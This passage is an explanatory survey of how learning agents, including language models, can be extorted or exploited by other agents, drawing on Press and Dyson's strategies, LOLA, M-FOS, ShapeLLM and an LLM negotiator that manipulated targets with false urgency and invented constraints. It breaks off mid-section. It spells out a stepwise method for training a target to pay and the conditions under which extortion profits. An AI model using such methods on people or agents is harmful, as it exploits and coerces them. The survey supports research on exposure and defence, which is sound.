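# Extortion of learning agents: how it works, the defences, and what they cost in computation

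## What extortion is, and why an agent that learns can be taught to pay

Extortion means making another agent hand something over by harming it, or threatening to, when it refuses. Inflicting the harm also leaves the extortioner worse off, so an extortioner does best when the target gives in without being harmed. Criminals extort shopkeepers, and software agents may come to extort one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists extortion among the forms of conflict that advanced AI could bring, and gives the example of someone hacking another person's AI system to limit its resources.

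An agent that learns from the consequences of its actions is easy to extort. If harm follows every refusal to pay and never follows a payment, the agent will learn to pay, even if no one has stated a threat.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on this problem uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give the conventional payoffs, shown here with the first player's points written first:

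| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The five-round games between language models in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) still use the same numbers.

In a single game, each player does better by defecting, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating. If the same two players play repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did before, and cooperating can then earn more than defecting. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

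Repetition also makes extortion possible. The extortioner wants the target to cooperate, since a player who cooperates gives up points and the other player gains them. The threat is defection, and a long run of it leaves both players with 1 point a round instead of 3. An extortioner cooperates often enough that the target gains by cooperating, and defects often enough to keep the larger share. Press and Dyson proved that some fixed strategies, which they call zero-determinant strategies, can enforce an unequal split of everything the two players earn above 1 point a round, however the target plays.

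### What a naive learner leaves out

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent can tell apart. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the policy of a player who remembers only the last round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 if the other player has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected.

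A reinforcement learner starts with some policy, often a random one, acts on it, and then adjusts it so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write one step of this process as

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the learner's policy and the other agent's policy. V₁ is the learner's expected total reward when the agents follow these policies, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The gradient ∇V₁ is the direction of change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size.

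An agent that learns this way is a naive learner. It improves its reward against the other agent's current policy, with θ₂ held fixed. The formula leaves out that the other agent may change too, partly in response to what the learner does. This omission can hurt learners even when no one is extorting them. When Foerster and colleagues had two naive learners with random starting policies play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both usually learned to defect.

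### Extortion and trade

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade using a default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it were simply looking after its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion threatens one of them with something worse. In the essay's example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob pays, both end up better off than if she presses it, as in a trade. It is still extortion, because by default Alice has no reason to spend $500 on ruining Bob, and he would keep his money.

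In the discussion of his post *Implicit extortion*, Paul Christiano offers a different test, based on what others expect an agent to do. Being expected to pay extortioners makes an agent worse off, because it brings more extortion, whereas being expected to pay trading partners makes it better off, because more of them will want to deal with it. Christiano allows that there might be better definitions, but his focuses on what matters most for a learner, which is whether a habit of paying attracts extortion or trade.

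One commenter objected that in both cases people pay only if they expect to be better off than by not paying. The commenter asked how the test would classify a $5 hamburger, a demand for $60 to keep a lock off someone's storage unit, and a café that makes slightly worse lattes for customers who don't tip. Even rain might count, since it "makes" people carry umbrellas. Christiano replied that people make threats because they expect them to change someone's behaviour, whereas rain falls regardless of who has an umbrella.

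That settles the rain example, and the hamburger is easy too. The storage unit depends on whether the $60 is overdue rent, and the latte depends on whether the barista would take the same care in a place where nobody ever tipped. So the test is clear only if you know how the other side would behave with no chance of payment, which is the default again. The line stays blurred under either definition. *Factors of extortion scenarios* includes the awkward case of a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency, which is technically extortion even though most people have reason to want it.

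A learning agent is in a worse position than Bob or the café's customers because its record of rewards contains only what followed paying and what followed refusing, not the reasons for those outcomes.

### Implicit extortion

In implicit extortion, the extortioner exploits that record without ever stating a threat. It harms the target each time the target fails to do what the extortioner wants, until the target learns the connection. In Christiano's most obvious example, the extortioner asks for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day the target does not pay. A person would recognize the extortion at once, but a reinforcement learner might only learn that paying works out better. In his subtler example, the extortioner runs a smear campaign every time the target changes its product. The target may be unable to distinguish the campaign from real customer complaints, so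 it learns to leave the product unchanged.

Getting started is the expensive part. An untrained target refuses most demands, and the extortioner would have to bear the cost of the harm nearly every time. Christiano describes a way round this, which begins with generosity:

1. The extortioner rewards payment. Each time the target sends $10, it gets $20 back.
2. Once the target has noticed that sending money works well, the extortioner cuts the reward towards $10. It leaves the target a small profit, so that the habit goes on getting stronger.
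3. Once the target pays consistently, the extortioner begins to punish refusals. It makes the punishment heavier while it withdraws what is left of the reward.
4. In the end the target gets nothing for paying except the absence of harm.

The learning rule does not distinguish between rewarding the target for paying and punishing it for refusing. Let p be the probability that the target pays, and let u(pay) and u(refuse) be what it earns by each choice. Its expected reward is p · u(pay) + (1 − p) · u(refuse), which rises with p at the rate u(pay) − u(refuse), so only the gap between the two payoffs matters. In step 1 the target gains $10 by paying and nothing by refusing, so the gap is $10. Suppose that by step 4 the demand has grown to $100 and the harm to $150. The target now loses $100 by paying and $150 by refusing, so the gap is $50. Although the target now loses money either way, its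 incentive to pay is five times as strong as in step 1.

### What it costs the extortioner

Even a well-trained target sometimes refuses, because reinforcement learners explore, meaning they occasionally try other actions in case one turns out better. Punishment is only needed when this happens, so the share of occasions on which the target explores, ε, determines how much effort the extortioner must keep putting into punishment. Christiano uses an ε of 10 percent, which he considers high for complex decisions because trying "something crazy" one time in ten is not a good idea.

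In his example, the extortioner has to spend $500 to do $150 of harm. Out of ten demands for $100, the target pays nine and refuses one. The extortioner takes in $900, spends $500 on the single punishment and keeps $400. It makes a profit even though the punishment costs it more than three times the damage done to the target.

Christiano then generalises with two ratios. Payment efficiency is what the extortioner gains from a payment divided by what the payment costs the target. Destructive efficiency is the harm to the target divided by what the harm costs the extortioner. Extortion can turn a profit, he writes, whenever

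payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε

In the example the left side is 1 × 0.3, comfortably above 0.1.

Taken literally, the condition would let this extortioner profit until the target refused 30 percent of the time, and that is too high. At a demand of $100 the extortioner earns 100(1 − ε) − 500ε dollars per demand on average, which falls to zero when the target refuses one time in six, or about 17 percent. The general condition assumes that the extortioner raises the demand to the full harm, just short of $150, where the target still barely prefers to pay. It also counts a payment on every occasion, even when the target refuses. With the higher demand but only the payments that really arrive, the break-even rate is 3 in 13, about 23 percent. (An extortioner that kept the demand at $100 could reach the same figure by punishing only slightly more than two refusals in three, because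 an average penalty just above $100 is enough to keep the target paying.)

The corrections hardly matter when ε is small, which is the more likely case. At 1 percent exploration, an extortioner who makes a hundred demands for $100 is left with $9,400 after costs. Christiano also thinks many extortioners would have better weapons than the one in his example, with a destructive efficiency above 1. Such an extortioner can profit from any learner that refuses less than half the time, if the payment is worth as much to the extortioner as it costs the target.

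If the target always refused, each demand would cost the extortioner in the example $500 and bring in nothing.

### Why the learner does not find its way to refusing

Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner that will never change is a mistake. Press and Dyson imagine a player who sets an extortionate strategy and goes to lunch, which makes the target's resistance futile. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that cooperating with an extortioner is in a learner's interest, even though the extortioner gains more. To escape, the learner would have to be aware that the extortioner can change its policy too.

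Refusing therefore helps the victim only by changing what happens later. The extortioner may give up, or others who hear of the refusal may never attempt extortion. Hammond and colleagues mention that a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives but build a reputation that saves more in the long run.

That gain comes too late for an ordinary reinforcement learner. Suppose the extortioner in Christiano's example would give up after twenty refusals in a row. Each refusal costs the target $50 more than paying would, so twenty cost an extra $1,000. Ten days without demands would make up for that, so refusing is a good investment. But a learner that explores one time in ten has about one chance in 10²⁰ of refusing twenty times running. After each isolated refusal, it has only a $150 loss to learn from, and the next update makes paying more likely again. Even if the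 demands did stop, the following updates would cover days with nothing to refuse, so the learner would not credit its refusals.

Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment, the problem of working out which past action led to a later reward. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a naive learner handles it. Play is divided into episodes, each a complete run of the repeated game. The learner credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, and changes its policy between episodes. If a refusal today makes the other agent play differently in the next episode, the learner doesn't count that effect. Christiano makes a version of this argument about reputation. The bad consequences of looking like an agent that gives in to extortion arrive over a longer period than the learner uses to adjust its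 policy, and he concludes that it is "basically impossible" for a reinforcement learning algorithm to learn to avoid them.

How far that holds depends on the speeds involved. An extortioner that gave up for good after one refusal, early in an episode, would teach the learner to refuse. Christiano argues that evolution also runs on blind correlation, yet suffers little extortion because few agents can plan over many generations of their target. He does see something like extortion where people can plan that far ahead, as with bacteria. People take extra care to wipe out bacteria that resist one antibiotic by using a second, which in effect punishes resistance. His argument also assumes an ordinary reward, and he accepts that it would no longer really apply if a designer rewarded the agent for vindictiveness.

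### Agents that plan ahead

Christiano expects a model-based agent to do no better. Such an agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and uses the model to choose among them. It would learn that failing to do what the extortioner wants causes something bad to happen, so it would plan to comply.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that simulates the next 15 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma before each move, using a model it has learned from earlier games. They trained it against opponents with random, fixed policies, froze it, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the planner, drawing it into cooperation on unfair terms. An agent without planning lost more in the same experiment. Its extortioner earned a reward of about 1.25, compared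 with about 0.9 for the planner's extortioner, in a game where mutual cooperation earns 1. Weis and colleagues leave open whether the planner was harder to exploit or the agent trained against it was worse at exploiting.

The result fits Christiano's prediction, but it does not test the most favourable case for planning. This planner had trained only against opponents with fixed policies, so it had no examples of an extortioner backing down. A planner with such examples might learn to hold out if its simulations ran far enough ahead to reach the point where the demands stop.

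Freezing the planner's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not protect it either, because it could still adapt to what it had seen so far in the game. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it too. A language model may therefore still learn to give in to extortion during one long interaction, even after its training is over.

A better decision theory would only partly help. Some theories recommend refusing because being the kind of agent that gives in invites extortion, but an agent can apply that reasoning only when it recognises extortion, and the smear campaign looks like customer opinion. Human organisations have the same weakness whenever they drop something because it has always gone badly, without knowing why. Christiano thinks agents that stopped acting on regularities they cannot explain would be at a disadvantage, because many of those regularities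 are useful and competitors would go on using them. He expects that everyone will have to accept some risk of implicit extortion, but he doubts that it changes the balance of influence among agents, since all of them can practise it.

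## How an extortioner exploits a learner: the mathematics and the experiments

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner can take most of the gains from cooperation without planning ahead or remembering more than the last round. It only has to choose four probabilities well, and Press and Dyson worked out how in 2012. Researchers have since built learning agents that reached similar strategies by trial and error. Some of those agents left their targets worse off than the targets would have been if they had refused to cooperate.

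### Four probabilities

CD means a round in which the extortioner cooperated and the target defected, and CC, DC and DD follow the same order. The extortioner cooperates with probability p₁ after CC, p₂ after CD, p₃ after DC and p₄ after DD. Press and Dyson found their strategies by setting a determinant to zero, hence the name "zero-determinant", but a shorter argument gives the same result.

Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD rounds in a long game. The extortioner cooperates in the CC and CD rounds, which make up v₁ + v₂ of the total. Another way to count the same moves is by the round that came before each of them, which gives p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. In a long game the two counts must agree, so

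(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

The target's play affects the four shares, but this equation holds however the target plays. If the extortioner makes the four coefficients proportional to some quantity that depends only on the outcome of a round, that quantity must average zero over the game.

The extortioner wants its own gains above 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, to be χ times the target's. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. The quantity to hold at zero is therefore the extortioner's gain minus χ times the target's gain. With their payoffs and a factor of 3, it works out like this:

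| Last round | Extortioner's points minus 1 | Target's points minus 1 | First gain − 3 × second gain | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, multiply the one before it by 1/26 and add 1 in the first two rows, where the coefficients are p₁ − 1 and p₂ − 1. If s_E and s_T are the average scores of the extortioner and the target, these probabilities enforce

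s_E − 1 = 3(s_T − 1)

The extortioner can set the multiplier, which Press and Dyson write as φ, to any positive value up to 1/13. Every value in this range keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1 and gives the same split. With a very small φ, the extortioner mostly repeats its own last move, so it responds slowly to the other player.

For any extortion factor χ, the four probabilities are 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 they become 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit-for-tat. Like tit-for-tat, an extortioner with χ > 1 always defects after mutual defection, but it also sometimes defects after both players have cooperated.

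### Why giving in is the best response

Against a target that always cooperates, only CC and DC rounds occur. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC and 7/26 after DC, so the share v₁ of CC rounds satisfies v₁ = (11/13)v₁ + (7/26)(1 − v₁), which gives v₁ = 7/11. The target earns 3 points in each CC round and nothing in each DC round, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 points in each CC round and 5 in each DC round, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

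No strategy earns the target more than always cooperating. Three times the extortioner's points plus twice the target's is 15 for CC, 10 for CD, 15 for DC and 5 for DD, so 3s_E + 2s_T is at most 15. Since the extortioner's strategy fixes s_E at 3s_T − 2, s_T is at most 21/11. A target that always cooperates reaches this limit, because only CC and DC then occur.

The target's average score cannot fall below 1 either, because the two players together earn at least 2 points in every round and the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the target's. If the target always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating for good, and both then earn 1 point a round.

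A learner can move from there to full cooperation in small steps. Suppose both players are stuck in mutual defection and the target cooperates once before going back to defecting. The target loses 1 point by cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. If it does, the target earns 5 points instead of 1, and this lasts two rounds on average because the extortioner cooperates again with probability 1/2 each round. The target's expected return is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points, for a net gain of about 1.15. The extortioner gains about 3.46 points from the same exchange, exactly three times as much.

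Press and Dyson tested whether such steps lead to full cooperation. They fixed the extortion factor at 5 and let the target change its strategy gradually, always in a direction that raised its own score. They tried many weightings of which parts of the strategy were easiest to change, and plotted ten. In every case the extortioner ended up with its maximum score of 3.94, and the target with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens, and it depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection gave each player 2.6 points instead of 1, the first concession would lower the target's score, and a target that began by always defecting would have no reason to start cooperating.

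Greed has a limit, because the target needs some reason to comply. These are the scores when the target cooperates fully:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 |

A longer memory does not help the target, since Press and Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the last round can impose the split on one who remembers everything. Changing strategy quickly does not help either. Even people often comply. In the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

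The same algebra lets a player fix the other's score. A player that cooperates with probability 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes holds its opponent to an average of 2 points, whatever the opponent does. Other probabilities can fix the score at any value from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson point out that a player could switch slowly between such strategies to reward any habit it chose, even some arbitrary property of the opponent's last thousand moves. A learner would see only that the habit raises its score. This is close to implicit extortion, with the rewards and punishments coming from the game's own payoffs.

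In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a discussion on the website Edge in June 2012, Press recalled how a computer search contributed to the discovery. His program, which searched for stable pairs of strategies, kept crashing, and the crashes all lay on one plane in the space of strategies. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false against an opponent that can fix the score. Press showed Dyson the problem, and a day later Dyson sent back the general equations.

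In the same discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" because evolution requires a population, and Press and Dyson's target adapts on its own. That makes the result more relevant to learning agents, since a single agent that follows its own reward gradient is a naive learner.

### From fixed strategies to opponent shaping

Press and Dyson's extortioner starts with the right probabilities of cooperating. An agent that has to discover extortion for itself must account for what the other agent will learn, which a naive learner does not do.

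Foerster and colleagues built this into a method called LOLA, for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Instead of the naive learner's V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make. If the other agent is a naive learner with step size η, that change is η · ∇₂V₂, and a first-order approximation leads to the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

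The first two terms are naive learning. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's reward depends on the other agent's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the agent's own policy would change the other agent's next update. Their product pushes the agent towards behaviour that teaches the other agent to act in ways that benefit the first.

Foerster and colleagues scored the prisoner's dilemma in years of prison. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients learned strategies consistent with tit-for-tat about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for naive learners. When LOLA played a naive learner, LOLA scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner still did better than the −1.99 it earned against another naive learner, so LOLA was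 leading it into unequal cooperation. Relative to mutual defection, LOLA gained about 1.6 times as much as the naive learner.

LOLA is limited in practice because it looks only one update ahead, assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, and needs the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. LOLA agents cooperated less when they had to estimate parameters in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour.

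LOLA can also learn reckless play. Lu and colleagues later tested it in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each lose 100 points if they crash. LOLA learned to drive straight and let the other driver swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged about −86 points.

Lu and colleagues built M-FOS, short for Model-Free Opponent Shaping, to look further ahead. M-FOS treats the whole learning process as a larger game, in which each move lasts an entire episode:

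1. M-FOS picks a policy and plays one episode with it.
2. The other agent updates its own policy in whatever way it normally does.
3. M-FOS looks at the result and picks its next policy.
4. After 100 episodes, M-FOS adjusts the way it picks policies so as to raise its total reward over all of them.

M-FOS can learn to give up reward in an early episode to change what the other agent does fifty episodes later. It doesn't need a formula for how the other agent learns, only observations of many agents as they learn.

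Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and published the better score for each pairing. One way was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a population of agents and makes random changes to it. The table compares the results against a naive learner, in Foerster and colleagues' payoffs:

| Agent facing the naive learner | Its score | Naive learner's score |
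|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| M-FOS, PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |

The last score is below the −2 that the learner could have had by always defecting. A fixed extortionate strategy cannot cause that, for the same reason that Press and Dyson's target never earns less than 1. M-FOS did so by changing policy between episodes. It played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner's updates were too small for it to reach the best response to each new policy before M-FOS switched again, so it kept cooperating at the wrong moments. Christiano's imagined extortioner trains its target in much the same way.

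To check that explanation, Lu and colleagues let the target see M-FOS's next policy before each episode and take a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and this time the two agents' scores fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in Press and Dyson's theory. If the target cooperated throughout, a score of −0.71 corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the learned strategy answers defection with defection, but usually, not always, answers cooperation with cooperation.

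Lu and colleagues believe that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover zero-determinant extortion. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add that M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the strategy, in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. If M-FOS had been developed a decade earlier, it might have found extortion before Press and Dyson did.

M-FOS could also exploit LOLA, though less reliably. When trained with a genetic algorithm, it scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but when trained with PPO, it scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02, which is nearly fair cooperation. Foerster and colleagues had found no gain from answering LOLA with a version that looked one level deeper, but they expected that a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

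In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS had access to the learner's exact policy after every episode, which made its task easier. In the Coin Game it had only past play to work from, but it still averaged 44 points against a PPO learner that lost about 25.

### Language models as shaper and target

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, asked whether one language model could do the same to another. They adapted the M-FOS approach into an algorithm called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024, and each played by producing a single letter. Their payoffs differ slightly from Press and Dyson's, since defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5:

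| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Shaper defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive learner received the rules and the last round as input, and updated its weights with PPO after every episode. The shaper, the agent trained to influence the other, also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred during the trial. It updated its weights only after the trial, to maximise its total reward across all five episodes. Its reward therefore depended partly on what the learner had learned during the trial.

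After training, each pair played 100 games. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.10. Two naive learners trained together earned 1.00 each. With these payoffs, a zero-determinant extortioner could earn at most about 3.67, and its target would then get 1 and have no reason left to comply.

The scores imply that the learner cooperated almost all the time while the shaper defected in about 24 rounds out of 25. The shaper reached this point in three phases. In the first, it cooperated often and then cut back sharply. In the second, it held its cooperation steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating. In the third, it cut most of its remaining cooperation.

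A learner earning 0.10 could defect in every round and earn at least 1, whatever the shaper did. Press and Dyson's target can't improve its earnings by refusing, because complying is its best response. Garcia Segura and colleagues' result is therefore exploitation that goes beyond extortion. The shaper may have used extortion earlier, but by the end the learner was complying even though it could have earned more by always defecting.

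It is less clear why the learner kept cooperating. M-FOS prevented its target from settling on a response by switching policies, but ShapeLLM's learner scored 0.10 even in the games after training, when the shaper's weights no longer changed. A likely reason is that the learner had almost stopped defecting, and so had hardly any examples of what defection would earn. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this directly, but another of their experiments shows how agents can get stuck in such a habit. When they listed the two actions in the opposite order, both agents began by cooperating about 99 percent of the time, and some runs stayed at mutual cooperation until the researchers added a bonus for exploring. The scores after training also do not show whether the learner would have gone back to defecting if it had kept learning.

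### Extortion and exploitation in the other games

Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In their version of chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 2 points each, and two who both go straight lose 5 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The last column shows what the learner could expect if it stopped playing along:

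| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner | Learner's payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | At least 1 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0, by playing at random |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | −5, if the shaper still goes straight |

Only the result in chicken looks like extortion. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the learner was right to give way because otherwise they would crash and both be hurt. In matching pennies there is nothing to extort, since whatever one player loses the other wins, and the shaper loses nothing by hurting the learner. The shaper only learned to predict the learner's moves, and the learner's safest choice was to play at random.

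Because of this difference, a learner that occasionally checked whether refusing would give it a higher payoff could escape the losses in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, but in chicken the same check would lead it to keep swerving.

### How robust the result is

The learner's starting policy made little difference. Language models choose some letters more readily than others, so Garcia Segura and colleagues could change how cooperative a learner was at the start by renaming the actions, for example to H and K. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for learners that began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. Trained shapers earned 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98 against them, respectively, and the learners got 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. The most cooperative learner did worst, and shapers had to treat the less cooperative ones well for longer. Results in matching pennies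 and chicken were about as lopsided as before.

Presenting the payoffs as a table had more effect. The shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to 3.50 and the learner's rose to 0.53, still well short of 1. Garcia Segura and colleagues suspect that the new format changed how the shaper itself began to play. Longer games of 50 or 100 rounds changed almost nothing.

They also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far, and in the prisoner's dilemma both still got 1.00. In chicken, the informed learner seemed to gain an edge, getting 2.60 to the other's 1.38, but when the researchers changed the other player's starting habits, it got 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00. Extra information within an episode is therefore not enough to explain the shaper's wins. But the learner's count reset after each episode,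 while the shaper's ran through the whole trial, so the check cannot separate the effect of that longer memory from the effect of rewarding the shaper over several episodes.

A bigger gap is that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each kind of learner and tested it with the learner it had trained with. A real extortioner would usually face its target without having practised on it hundreds of times. These experiments don't show that a shaper could exploit a learner it hadn't trained with.

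### Shaping a learner towards cooperation

The same technique can help the learner. In the stag hunt, two players get 4 points each if they both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. A player who hunts a hare alone gets 3 points, and if both hunt hares, each gets 1. Two naive learners ended up hunting hares in nine runs out of ten, and their average score across all runs was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stags and scored 3.96.

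Here the shaper's interests matched the learner's. To align them in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to raise the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The learner earned 2.86, almost the full 3 points for mutual cooperation.

Small differences in the reward matter. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperates and the other player defects. The Cooperative AI Foundation had better results with M-FOS, which led its opponents into full cooperation when its goal was the average reward of both players. The foundation thinks equal cooperation with a strong shaper will need an outside incentive, because M-FOS extorted weaker learners whenever its goal was only its own reward.

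### Which deployed systems are exposed

The Cooperative AI Foundation concluded from M-FOS's success that naive learning and LOLA are unsafe for real-world use. How far this conclusion applies to a deployed system depends on whether its weights change in response to the agents it interacts with.

Systems that keep training on their own interactions are the most exposed. Foerster and colleagues gave the example of self-driving cars whose maker collects data from the whole fleet and periodically sends out a new policy. Lu and colleagues suggested that M-FOS might shape trading models, recommendation systems and anything else that trains on real-world data. Garcia Segura and colleagues named language models that learn continually, but did not identify one in use.

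Even a system of this kind is harder to shape than the learner in ShapeLLM, which updated after every episode on games against a single opponent. A company that retrains a model every few months mixes one extortioner's interactions with everyone else's. In Christiano's example, paying costs $100 and an extortioner does $150 of harm to a target that refuses. If the system cannot tell extortioners from harmless people who make the same demand, it will learn to pay only if more than two-thirds of all those making the demand would punish a refusal. An extortioner does better if the system can recognise it, because the system can then learn a separate response to it. The long wait between updates also makes the extortioner's training slow and expensive.

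A language model whose weights stay fixed during use may still learn in context to give in to extortion, as the planner that Weis and colleagues tested did. The habit lasts only as long as the text in the model's context or any notes it carries over.

Such a model might at least avoid the worst losses. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that off-the-shelf reasoning models can, without further training, infer an opponent's strategy from its past moves and eventually play the best response to it. Such an agent would cooperate with Press and Dyson's extortioner, since that is the best response, but it would not keep accepting 0.10 points when defecting earns at least 1. The proof holds only in the long run and under assumptions about how the models reason. The experiments paired models with copies of themselves, so no model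 faced an opponent that was trying to exploit it.

The question is becoming more practical. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and says that interactions between agents could come to outnumber those involving people.

### Larger models, richer games and free language

Gemma-2-2b-it is tiny by current standards, and Garcia Segura and colleagues did not let it reason before it answered. They do not know whether larger models would be harder to exploit, better at exploiting others, or both. If both are true, the outcome would depend on which side had the stronger model.

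Newer shaping methods can already handle richer settings than a game with two moves. One of them, Advantage Alignment, changes the ordinary reinforcement-learning update by adding a term. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would expect on average. With one other agent, the added term is proportional to

(sum of the agent's own past advantages) × (the other agent's advantage now)

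where older advantages count for less. If things have gone well for the agent so far, the term favours actions that benefit the other. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the other. The agent thus rewards and punishes without having to simulate anyone's learning. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the method to investment, and notes that it works with more than two agents, continuous choices and incomplete information. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to language models that talk to each other and hold private information. Its aim is agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, so it does not settle how well a selfish shaper would do under the same conditions.

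Negotiating in free text may make agents easier to exploit. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an opponent optimised for profit negotiated with language-model agents in four games. It created urgency, appealed to supposed procedures and invented plausible constraints, and made little use of the tricks that security filters look for, such as instructions hidden in a message. Some targets accepted losses they could easily have avoided. The opponent persuaded its targets rather than slowly training them, but the result still weakens the hope that a capable model will at least refuse a deal worse than no deal.

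## The view that mutual extortion settles into cooperation

Most of the experiments so far had an extortioner on one side only. Some researchers argue that being extortable becomes useful when both sides can extort. Two naive learners usually end up defecting, and neither can escape this alone, because cooperating with a player who always defects only loses points. An agent that can extort has a reason to leave mutual defection, since it profits from drawing the other into cooperation. If both agents can extort, each is also the other's target, and each learns to give in. Making agents impossible to extort would remove the pressure to do so.

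Meulemans and colleagues developed this argument with agents that shape each other's learning over many games, and Weis and colleagues extended it to agents that learn in context.

### Two extortioners in one game

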